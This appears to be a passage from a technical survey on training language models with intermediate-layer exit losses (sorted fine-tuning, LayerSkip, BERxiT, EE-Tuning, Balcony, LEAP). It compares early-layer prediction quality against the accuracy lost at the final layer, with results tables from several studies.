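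The scores at layers 12 and 16 are unreliable because the judge, PandaLM, had never been trained on gibberish and could not assess it. It rated the full sorted model 0.688 ahead of the standard model's layer 12 but 0.900 ahead of the standard model's layer 20, which would mean that layer 12 wrote better than layer 20. Kavehzadeh and colleagues therefore had people check six comparisons with the standard model's layer 12, three with the original head and three with a new one, and report that the sorted model's layers 12, 16 and 20 did significantly better. The judge's error seems to have favoured the standard model, so it doesn't explain the sorted model's lead in the middle layers.

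In one printed example, the task was to summarize notes on a meeting. With new heads, layer 20 of the standard model repeated "meeting held", and layer 28 was the first to produce a summary that made sense, though it left out most of the small words. The sorted model's layer 16 wrote grammatical sentences but invented much of the content. Its layer 20 got almost everything right, but the notes assigned the data analysis to Rose and the summary didn't. On an easier task, choosing one of four labels, the right answer appeared at layer 24 with the new heads and at layer 20 in the sorted model. Harder requests still failed at much later layers. When asked for crime novels, the sorted model's layer 28 repeatedly recommended *The Great Gatsby*.

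A test without a judge gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, the sorted model gave the exact answer more often than the standard model at every intermediate depth, with or without new heads. For example, the sorted model correctly placed an airport in Brunei from layer 20 upward, while the standard model with its original head did so only at layer 32.

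The sorted model's early predictions were much better for instructions than for trivia. They were tested with speculative decoding, in which an intermediate layer drafts a few tokens ahead and the full model checks them. When layer 12 of 40 drafted the tokens, the full model rejected 37 percent of them on instructions and 72 percent on trivia. With layer 20, it rejected 26 and 66 percent. Answers to instructions contain many routine words that an early layer can predict, whereas a trivia answer is almost entirely the fact itself.

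### More than readout mismatch?

The failure of the new heads suggests that the original head's poor fit was not the only problem, because a well-trained linear head can compensate for any invertible linear change in the hidden states, such as a rotation.

However, these heads may not have been well trained. They were trained at a learning rate of 0.00002 for one epoch, or roughly 200 to 1,600 updates, depending on how one reads the stated batch size. Each started from a head fitted to the last layer. In Kaplan's test, a fitted matrix turned an almost useless readout into one that gave an acceptable token most of the time. A change that large may need more training than the new heads received.

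Judging whole answers also makes small error rates look large. A readout that gets 90 percent of tokens right has only a 12 percent chance of getting 20 in a row right, and each wrong token becomes part of the text from which the layer predicts the next one. This helps reconcile the gibberish with Shan and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 chat models reach their final choice of token well before the last layer. A model that always stopped at the average layer where this happens would still get many tokens wrong, and its text would soon become incoherent.

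In *You Need Multiple Exiting*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier experiment with OFA, a model that handles both images and text. OFA has six encoder layers, which process the input, and six decoder layers, which write the output. When the fine-tuned model wrote captions, its intermediate states failed to predict its final output. Adding a loss at every decoder layer raised the caption score with early exit from 117.9 to 137.0 and the estimated time saved from 25 to 40 percent. The full model, fine-tuned the standard way, scored 146.7. On a task with a single answer, deciding whether a picture supports a statement, the extra losses raised accuracy only from 87.0 to 88.5 percent. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up from word to word.

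For the LLaMA models, the first token of each answer gives a cleaner comparison because no earlier errors can affect it. Kavehzadeh and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the same model's final prediction, using the original head in the standard model. At layer 20, the divergence was 5.7 in the standard model and 1.2 in the sorted one, and at layer 12 it was 8.4 and 1.6. Intermediate losses therefore made a large difference even without accumulated errors. However, the measurement didn't include the new heads, so it doesn't separate mismatch from missing information.

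The hidden states changed less than one might expect from these figures. At the first token, the cosine similarity between the states at layer 20 and the final layer was 0.4 in the standard model and 0.5 in the sorted one.

The comparison with new heads also mixes two effects of the intermediate losses, which fit the states to the head and train the lower layers to complete more of the computation by layer 20. The sorted model could therefore beat any readout on the standard model even if standard tuning had removed nothing. Its lead shows that the lower layers can learn to produce answers, but it doesn't show what they could do before.

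### Separately trained shallow models

To find out how well a shallow stack could do on its own, Kavehzadeh and colleagues cut the pretrained model off after layer 12, 20, 28 or 36. They then fine-tuned each shortened model separately for two epochs, so that its layers served only one prediction. The sorted model's scores against these models, at the same depth, were:

| Layers | Sorted model trained for two epochs | Sorted model trained for four epochs |
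|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.050 | 0.138 |
| 20 | −0.168 | 0.032 |
| 28 | −0.085 | 0.038 |
| 36 | −0.056 | 0.044 |

With equal training, the model trained to predict from eight depths at once made slightly worse intermediate predictions than the shallow models did. With twice as much training, its intermediate predictions were better than theirs, though the shallow models might also have improved with two more epochs.

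The shallow models also show that the pretrained lower layers were a good starting point for learning to write answers. Two passes through 52,000 examples were enough for the first 20 layers to write about as well as the sorted model's layer 20. Since this fine-tuning changed the layers, they may not have been able to write answers before it.

### Failing to create and destroying

The main comparisons in both LLaMA 2 studies include models tuned with and without intermediate losses, but not the pretrained model. They therefore don't show whether standard tuning made intermediate predictions worse or just failed to improve them. Suppose that at layer 20, a model predicts 10 percent of the tokens in a set of answers correctly after standard tuning and 60 percent after tuning with intermediate losses. If the pretrained model also scored 10 percent, standard tuning left accuracy at that layer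 unchanged, but if it scored 40 percent, standard tuning lowered it.

Varshney and colleagues explain their result by saying that standard tuning "does not explicitly teach the intermediate layers" to generate tokens. This is probably right for predictions read through the original head. That readout already fails in the middle of some pretrained models, so there may have been little usable text at layer 20 for fine-tuning to destroy. The tuned lens trained on LLaMA also works on Vicuna, which is evidence against a thorough reorganisation of the middle layers.

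It is still uncertain whether standard tuning reduces what a well-fitted readout can recover from intermediate layers. One could test this by training new heads on the frozen pretrained and standard-tuned models, with the same answers and number of updates, and comparing their next-token losses at each depth. Scores from a judge would be less suitable, because a pretrained model that doesn't follow instructions would score badly whatever its middle layers contained.

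A second test would start sorted fine-tuning from the standard-tuned model instead of the pretrained weights. If the middle layers then took longer to reach the same loss, standard tuning would have made the task harder for them to learn. If they reached it sooner, standard tuning would have prepared them for the task, even though they produced gibberish after it.

### Newer models

Later work uses newer models, but it mostly aims for faster inference and rarely includes a matched model trained with a loss only at the final layer. In *GREEN-CODE*, Ilager, Briem and Brandic (2025) used the LITE loss to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B and OPT 2.7B to complete code. They gave the exits in the lower half of the stack 70 percent of the total weight and the final layer only 10 percent. In the Llama model, layer 10 of 28 then scored about 0.3 on CodeBLEU, which compares generated code with a reference on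 a scale from 0 to 1, and the last layer scored 0.4. That is a good result for a layer about a third of the way up, but Ilager and colleagues compared it only with full-depth models, so it isn't clear how much of it came from the intermediate losses.

Intermediate losses have also worked in models that pass the hidden state through the same block of layers several times. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports that such versions of Gemma could learn to exit after an earlier pass without lowering quality at the last one, though they needed further training on 15 billion tokens. Hůla and colleagues used losses at every layer of newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but for sentiment classification instead of text generation. Wei and colleagues found low skip rates in recent models used as released, so their results don't show what training with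 intermediate losses could achieve.

A stronger readout may achieve more than changing the layers. Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Balcony*, kept Llama 3 8B frozen and added one trainable transformer layer at each exit, followed by the original head. Each added layer began as a copy of the model's last layer and learned to match the full model's predictions. The researchers compared this with LayerSkip, which trains the whole model with a loss at every layer and randomly skips layers during training. The table gives accuracy in percent for exits that use the same number of parameters (not counting embeddings):

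| Parameters used | Average of five tests: Balcony | Average of five tests: LayerSkip | MMLU: Balcony | MMLU: LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 63.2 | 56.3 | 48.3 | 37.8 |
| 4.4 billion | 69.9 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
| 4.7 billion | 71.6 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 59.1 |

The full model has 6.9 billion parameters and scores 74.3 on average and 65.0 on MMLU. Balcony came within a point of that MMLU score with a little under two thirds of the parameters, without changing any of the full model's layers. With half the parameters, it fell far short. LayerSkip's MMLU score showed a similar jump between those two sizes, which suggests that the answers to many MMLU questions become readable only in the upper part of the middle layers.

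These results weaken the case that the new heads on LLaMA 2 failed because the information was missing. A transformer layer can combine features in ways a linear head can't, and it can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so one more layer might recover information that a new head can't. As with SimLens, though, part of the success comes from continuing the model's computation and not just reading its intermediate results. Jamialahmadi and colleagues also used a pretrained model and mostly tested short answers, so their result doesn't show how well a frozen instruction-tuned model could write long text from its middle layers.

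How much an added layer can recover also depends on pretraining. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) describes models of 270 to 906 million parameters, some pretrained with layer dropout, which randomly skips layers so that the model learns to work without them. When Balcony-type exits were added to the frozen models, the exits had lower losses in the models pretrained with layer dropout, at all three sizes. Some of the differences between fine-tuned models at intermediate layers may therefore exist before fine-tuning, which is another reason to measure the pretrained model at the same depths.

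## What good intermediate predictions cost at the final layer

A model can usually learn to make good predictions at its middle layers without losing much accuracy at the final one. In most experiments that measured this loss, it was between zero and three percentage points. Training only the exits, on a frozen model, leaves the final layer's accuracy unchanged, but the early predictions are then much worse.

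### Four ways to train the exits

Suppose a model has an exit at each of its L layers, with losses ℒ_1 to ℒ_L. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *BERxiT*, compared three ways to fine-tune such a model, and Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, proposed a fourth:

- Joint training minimises the sum ℒ_1 + … + ℒ_L and adjusts the model and all its exits together.
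- Two-stage training first minimises ℒ_L alone, which is standard fine-tuning. It then freezes the model and trains the other exits.
- Alternating training minimises ℒ_L alone on odd steps and the whole sum on even steps.
- Mixed training minimises ℒ_L alone until the model stops improving, then minimises the whole sum and adjusts everything.

Two-stage training leaves the final prediction the same as in standard fine-tuning, so it is the baseline for measuring how much the other methods reduce final-layer performance. Its exits also show how well newly trained classifiers can predict from the intermediate layers of a model fine-tuned in the standard way.

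Alternating training is close to joint training with different loss weights. Over two steps, the last layer's loss ℒ_L counts twice and every other loss counts once. With small steps of plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as doubling the last layer's weight. In a 12-layer model, that raises the last layer's share of the total weight from 8 to 15 percent.

### Results on BERT

Xin and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on six classification tasks. Two-stage training gave the best results at the final layer but much worse ones at intermediate layers. Joint training did best in the early layers, but alternating training beat it in the later ones. Joint and alternating training differed most on the two smallest datasets, which have 2,500 and 3,700 training examples. The researchers suggest that so few examples can't train all the layers well at once.

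The paper shows the layer-by-layer comparison only in plots, but it gives numbers for early exit after alternating training. On sentiment, BERT kept 98 percent of its usual score while skipping 65 percent of its layers, and 94 percent while skipping 87 percent. On inference between sentences, it kept 97 percent while skipping 57 percent.

On the two small datasets, alternating training even raised the scores of ALBERT's last layers above those from standard fine-tuning. ALBERT's layers share their weights, so a loss at an intermediate layer also trains the last one, which may explain the improvement.

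Kubaty and colleagues tested all four methods with BERT on two tasks, sorting newsgroup posts by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. The percentages in the column headings are the average share of the full model's compute that the system may use. The topic results are accuracies in percent, and the similarity results are mean squared errors, where lower is better.

| Training | Topics, 25% | Topics, 50% | Topics, no limit | Similarity, 25% | Similarity, 50% | Similarity, no limit |
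|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 68.5 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 2.37 | 1.55 | 0.51 |
| Joint | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 1.70 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Alternating | 83.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 85.0 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 2.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

With no limit on compute, joint training lowered the score on topics by about one point and did not measurably lower it on similarity. The one-point drop is uncertain because the standard deviations over three runs were 0.3 to 0.6 points. Mixed training matched two-stage training on both tasks.

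The differences are much larger at low compute. At a quarter of the compute, joint training was 16 points ahead of two-stage training on topics. This shows that the early layers can learn to do much better when they have their own losses. It doesn't show that standard fine-tuning damaged them, because this comparison, like the LLaMA 2 ones, had no pretrained baseline.

Kubaty and colleagues write that alternating training always does worse than joint and mixed training. But on similarity, alternating training was far better than mixed training at a quarter of the compute and about equal to it otherwise.

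### Why joint and two-stage training fall short

Kubaty and colleagues measured each exit's influence on training by the cosine similarity between the gradient of its loss and the total gradient. In an image network, the middle exits had the most influence under joint training, while the deepest exits had the most under mixed training, so with mixed training the early layers mainly kept supporting the later predictions.

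In two-stage training, the early hidden states can't adapt to their exits, and a stronger exit only partly compensates. With a small image transformer at a quarter of the compute, replacing each single-layer exit with a two-layer network raised two-stage accuracy from 26 to 34 percent, while mixed training reached 44 percent with single-layer exits.

Weighting the losses of different exits can partly replace changing the order of training. In another image network, giving deeper exits larger weights raised the accuracy of joint training by 1.1 points at full compute but lowered it by 1.7 points at a quarter of that compute. Under mixed training, where the deep exits already had the most influence, the same weights added only about 0.3 points at full compute.

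The image test most relevant to fine-tuning started from a large pretrained transformer:

| Training | Accuracy at 35% of compute | Accuracy at full compute |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 28.5% | 90.0% |
| Joint | 73.2% | 87.9% |
| Mixed | 73.4% | 88.2% |

Adding the intermediate losses lowered the score at full compute by about two points, several times the variation between runs, and mixed training hardly reduced that drop. For a smaller transformer trained from scratch on the same images, mixed training beat joint training by 3.8 points. Pretraining probably already provides most of the benefit of mixed training's first stage.

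Kubaty and colleagues kept training until no exit had improved for a set number of epochs, so stopping too soon doesn't explain the worse performance at the final layer. On one image dataset, this took an average of 523 epochs for two-stage training, 1,166 for mixed and 1,610 for joint. Adding losses at intermediate layers can therefore also lengthen training, as it did when LITE needed extra epochs on LLaMA 2.

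Another way to avoid conflicts between exits is to let only one exit's loss adjust each weight. *Finding the SWEET Spot* (2023) did this with BERT and the related model DeBERTa on seven text-classification tasks. The exits did 1.1 percent better on average than with ordinary early-exit training. Most of the gain was at the early exits, where the gradients had conflicted more.

The lower layers may then not learn what the upper ones need. Kubaty and colleagues tried a related method that trains the exits one after another from the bottom up, each with only its own part of the model. BERT's final-layer accuracy on topic classification fell to 79.8 percent, almost six points below two-stage training, and its final-layer error on similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

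*ACL* (2026) addresses a different conflict in BERT, between the main loss and an added loss that pulls each text's hidden state towards a learned vector for its label. It drops the added loss whenever the two conflict. It also uses a deeper exit to guide the training of the shallower ones. The paper reports that its models with exits perform much better than the baselines.

### Training only the exits

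Leaving a large model frozen avoids the expense of retraining it. *EE-Tuning* added exits to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and trained only the exits. None of the weights that produce the final layer's prediction change, so that prediction can't get worse. However, an exit that emits a wrong token with high confidence can still make the generated text worse.

The exits that worked best had a small feed-forward network in front of their own normalisation and output matrix. Exits with a whole transformer layer reached a lower training loss but took longer to run, so they saved less time. With exits at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, the models ran 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast and had comparable scores on the test tasks. Training used 1.3 billion tokens, and training a single exit on the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 GPU hours.

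The researchers acknowledge that freezing the model limits what the exits can do, since its layers learned to support the final output. So after training the exits, they also tried training the whole 7-billion-parameter model. The losses at the exits kept falling, while the final layer's loss dropped quickly and then stayed flat. They suggest that such training could improve the exits without harming the full model. But they started from a chat model and trained it on general pretraining data, so the flat loss doesn't show that the model still answered questions as well as before.

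Exits can also improve the final output directly. *EE-Tuning* cites earlier work on models of up to 355 million parameters that used several exits together for this purpose.

### LayerSkip

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, trained the whole model and combined two techniques. The first is layer dropout. Counting layers from 0 to L − 1, the chance of skipping layer l in training is

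p_l = p_max · (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

With p_max = 0.2, the chance of skipping a layer during training rises from zero at the first layer to about 8 percent halfway up and 20 percent at the last. Skipping late layers more often makes the model rely less on them.

The second technique adds a loss at every layer, computed with the model's own output head. The weight on each loss grows roughly with the square of the layer's depth. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying all these losses at every training step slowed training and lowered accuracy at the last layer, so they either applied them to a few layers at a time in rotation or switched them on one by one, starting from the last layer and moving toward the first.

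One test of LayerSkip used a 24-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands. Only an exact match counted as correct. After standard fine-tuning, exiting at layer 12 gave no correct commands. With LayerSkip, 77 percent were correct, but accuracy at the final layer fell by 3 percent.

Once all the losses were turned on, layer 12 had only 2.9 percent of the total loss weight and the final layer had 12 percent. As with LITE, a small share of the loss was enough to help an intermediate layer.

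Elhoushi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama on code. Its early layers improved clearly, and accuracy at the last layer hardly changed.

The most detailed figures come from continued pretraining of Llama 2 7B on 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion. The table compares the released models with the LayerSkip versions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

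| Model and layer | MMLU | TriviaQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | 38.9 → 40.2% | 0.6 → 11.8% | 1,900 → 8.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 32 | 46.0 → 43.1% | 58.5 → 56.8% | 4.32 → 4.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 27.6 → 38.1% | 0 → 14.8% | 110,000 → 12.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 32 | 66.5 → 60.5% | 65.5 → 62.5% | 5.63 → 5.38 |

Llama 3's six-point drop on MMLU is one of the largest declines in final-layer performance in this literature. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that the newer model's middle layers start out with much higher perplexity, which makes them harder to improve without harming the last layer.

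The extra training data may also have caused part of the drop. The researchers didn't continue pretraining the same models on the same data without LayerSkip. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (Bae, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary further training on new data, without any exits, lowered Gemma 2B's average score on seven tests by 1.6 points after 15 billion tokens and by 3.1 points after 60 billion.

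LayerSkip is mainly used for speculative decoding, where a wrong early prediction slows generation but doesn't change the output. The early predictions therefore don't have to be right, and the only loss of quality is the one at the final layer. The command model ran about twice as fast this way.

### How much weight an intermediate loss needs

Bae and colleagues measured the trade-off most directly, by testing a range of loss weights on one model. (The dissertation *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* includes the same study.) They converted the 18-layer Gemma 2B into a recursive model, which passes the hidden state through its nine layers twice. They trained the converted model for 15 billion tokens so that it could recover from the change, then for another 15 billion with an extra loss on the prediction after the first pass.

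The table gives the weight of that loss relative to the final one, the average accuracy on seven tests after each pass, and the final perplexity on a collection of books:

| Relative weight of first-pass loss | Accuracy after first pass | Accuracy after second pass | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model frozen, only the head adapted | 35.0% | 51.7% | 16.21 |
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% | 15.23 |
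| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% | 15.31 |
| 0.1 | 47.1% | 52.5% | 15.37 |
| 0.3 | 48.5% | 52.2% | 15.75 |
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.5% | 16.55 |

The second round of training probably explains why models with intermediate-loss weights of up to 0.3 make better final predictions than the frozen model, whose final scores are from before that training. The model with a weight of 0.01 is a better baseline, because it had the same additional training and almost no intermediate loss. Compared with it, a weight of 0.1 raised first-pass accuracy by 5 points, left final accuracy about the same and made final perplexity about 1 percent worse. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 added another 2.7 points to first-pass accuracy but lowered final accuracy by 2 points.

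Also training the first pass to match the model's own final predictions helped a little. With this added training and a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 48.0 percent after the first pass and 52.6 percent after the second.

The timing of the loss also mattered. When Bae and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 during the first 15 billion tokens, while the model was still recovering from the conversion, final accuracy was 50.2 percent, 1.5 points lower than after the same amount of training without the intermediate loss. First-pass accuracy was 49.2 percent, so the same weight favoured the early prediction more. This agrees with Kubaty and colleagues' argument for training the model first and adding the other losses afterwards.

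### Layers that can specialise

In the model above, both passes use exactly the same weights. Bae and colleagues also built versions in which each pass has its own LoRA additions, so that a layer can do something different the second time. These trained for 60 billion tokens before the exit training. The table gives average accuracies for some of them and for one fully shared model:

| Model | First pass, after exit training | Final, before exit training | Final, after exit training |
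|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fully shared | 42.0% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Pythia 1B, LoRA of rank 128 | 37.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 2B, LoRA of rank 512, weight 0.1 | 41.7% | 58.4% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2B, LoRA of rank 512, weight 0.3 | 44.0% | 58.4% | 55.2% |

In Pythia, the LoRA additions raised final accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered first-pass accuracy by 4.2. In Gemma, tripling the weight on the intermediate loss raised first-pass accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered final accuracy by one point. The intermediate loss probably doesn't account for the whole 2.2-point drop at a weight of 0.1, since the original Gemma 2B lost 1.3 points when it was trained on another 15 billion tokens without exits.

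Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to how gradients flow. If both passes share all their weights, the final loss also trains the first pass to predict well. Giving each pass its own LoRA weights lets the first specialise in preparing the hidden state for the second. Layers in an ordinary transformer can specialise even more, because each has its own weights. Training on only the final loss may therefore improve early predictions less in an ordinary transformer than in a recursive model.

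### One classifier for all layers

Exits can share a single output head, as in LayerSkip, or each have their own. A shared head saves memory. In the smallest GPT-2, with 768 entries in its hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each separate head would add about 39 million weights. But a shared head restricts the hidden states more, because every layer has to represent its prediction along the same directions as the final layer.

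Jiang and colleagues call their version aligned training. It applies one classifier W to every layer and averages the losses:

ℒ = (1/L) · Σ_l CE(W h_l, y)

where CE is the cross-entropy and y the correct label or next token. They used it on image transformers, on BERT for text classification and on GPT-2 for text generation. They report that accuracy then rises from layer to layer and that early exit works about as well as with separate classifiers. If that holds generally, the restriction costs little. They also describe their work as the first to show that one classifier is enough, though LITE, sorted fine-tuning and LayerSkip share a head in the same way.

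### An exit loss for embedding models

Embedding models turn a sentence into a vector for search and comparison, so early exit needs an intermediate vector that is close to the final one. *LEAP* trains for this directly while distilling a 12-layer model from a larger one. One part of its exit loss is, for each layer l before the last,

σ(10 · (0.98 − cos(e_l, e_L)))

where e_l is the sentence's vector at that layer. The value falls from almost 1 when the two vectors are unrelated to 0.45 when they point the same way. Training treats e_L as fixed in this term, so the term pulls the intermediate vector towards the final one and not the reverse. A similar term pulls it towards the larger model's final vector.

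The system stops processing an input when the vectors of two successive layers have a cosine of at least 0.95. With the exit loss, 91.9 percent of inputs stopped by layer 7, whereas without it none stopped before layer 12. The model ran 1.61 times as fast on single inputs. Its score on sentence similarity, a rank correlation with human ratings, fell from 0.777 to 0.760.

The score of 0.760 is for vectors taken at the layer where each input stopped, so both the training and stopping early contribute to the drop. The training seems to account for most of it, because with a stricter threshold, inputs ran through 11.1 layers on average and the score was still only 0.762.

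The pattern was different on five search datasets. At full depth, the model with the exit loss scored slightly higher on average than the one without it (0.107 versus 0.104), but stopping the exit-loss model early lowered its score to 0.092. Sentence similarity may be too easy to show what the upper layers contribute, since a separate model with only seven layers scored 0.792 on it, higher than either 12-layer model.

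### When the cost is negligible

The next table summarizes the main results. In entries with an arrow, the first figure is from training with little or no intermediate loss.

| Method | What training may change | Early result | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage BERT, topics, Kubaty and colleagues | Model first, then only the exits | 68.5% at a quarter of the compute | 85.5% |
| Joint BERT, topics, Kubaty and colleagues | Everything | 84.2% at a quarter of the compute | 84.5% |
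| Mixed BERT, topics, Kubaty and colleagues | Everything, in two steps | 85.0% at a quarter of the compute | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, *EE-Tuning* | Only the exits | 1.2–1.6 times as fast with comparable scores | Unchanged |
| Commands, 1.5B model, Elhoushi and colleagues | Everything | 0 → 77% at layer 12 of 24 | 3% lower |
| Recursive Gemma, weight 0.1, Bae and colleagues | Everything | 42.1 → 47.1% after the first pass | 52.4 → 52.5% |
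| Sentence similarity, *LEAP* | Everything | 0 → 91.9% of inputs stop by layer 7 of 12 | 0.777 → about 0.76 |

The final layer's performance dropped very little when the model had already learned the task and the intermediate loss had about a tenth of the final loss's weight. The drop was clearer when the losses were weighted more equally, when the intermediate losses started before the model had recovered from a major change, or when there was little training data. More training can reduce the drop, but in the pretrained image transformer, a drop of about two points remained even after training had converged.

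Pretraining also limits how good the early predictions can get. Xin and colleagues took the first 12 layers of the 24-layer BERT, attached a single classifier and fine-tuned them as a separate model, so no other exit could interfere. This model scored lower than the ordinary 12-layer BERT, by 5.9 points on a paraphrase task and 4.0 points on matching questions to answers, even though its layers are larger. They conclude that pretraining with an output only at the top makes the lower layers less useful for early exit, and suggest adding exits during pretraining.

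Someone who only wants to preserve a model's existing intermediate predictions could freeze every layer up to the exit and fine-tune the rest, which would leave the hidden states at that exit unchanged. But this could hurt performance on some tasks. In *DiaBlo*'s arithmetic experiment, for example, training only upper layers worked much worse than training early ones.
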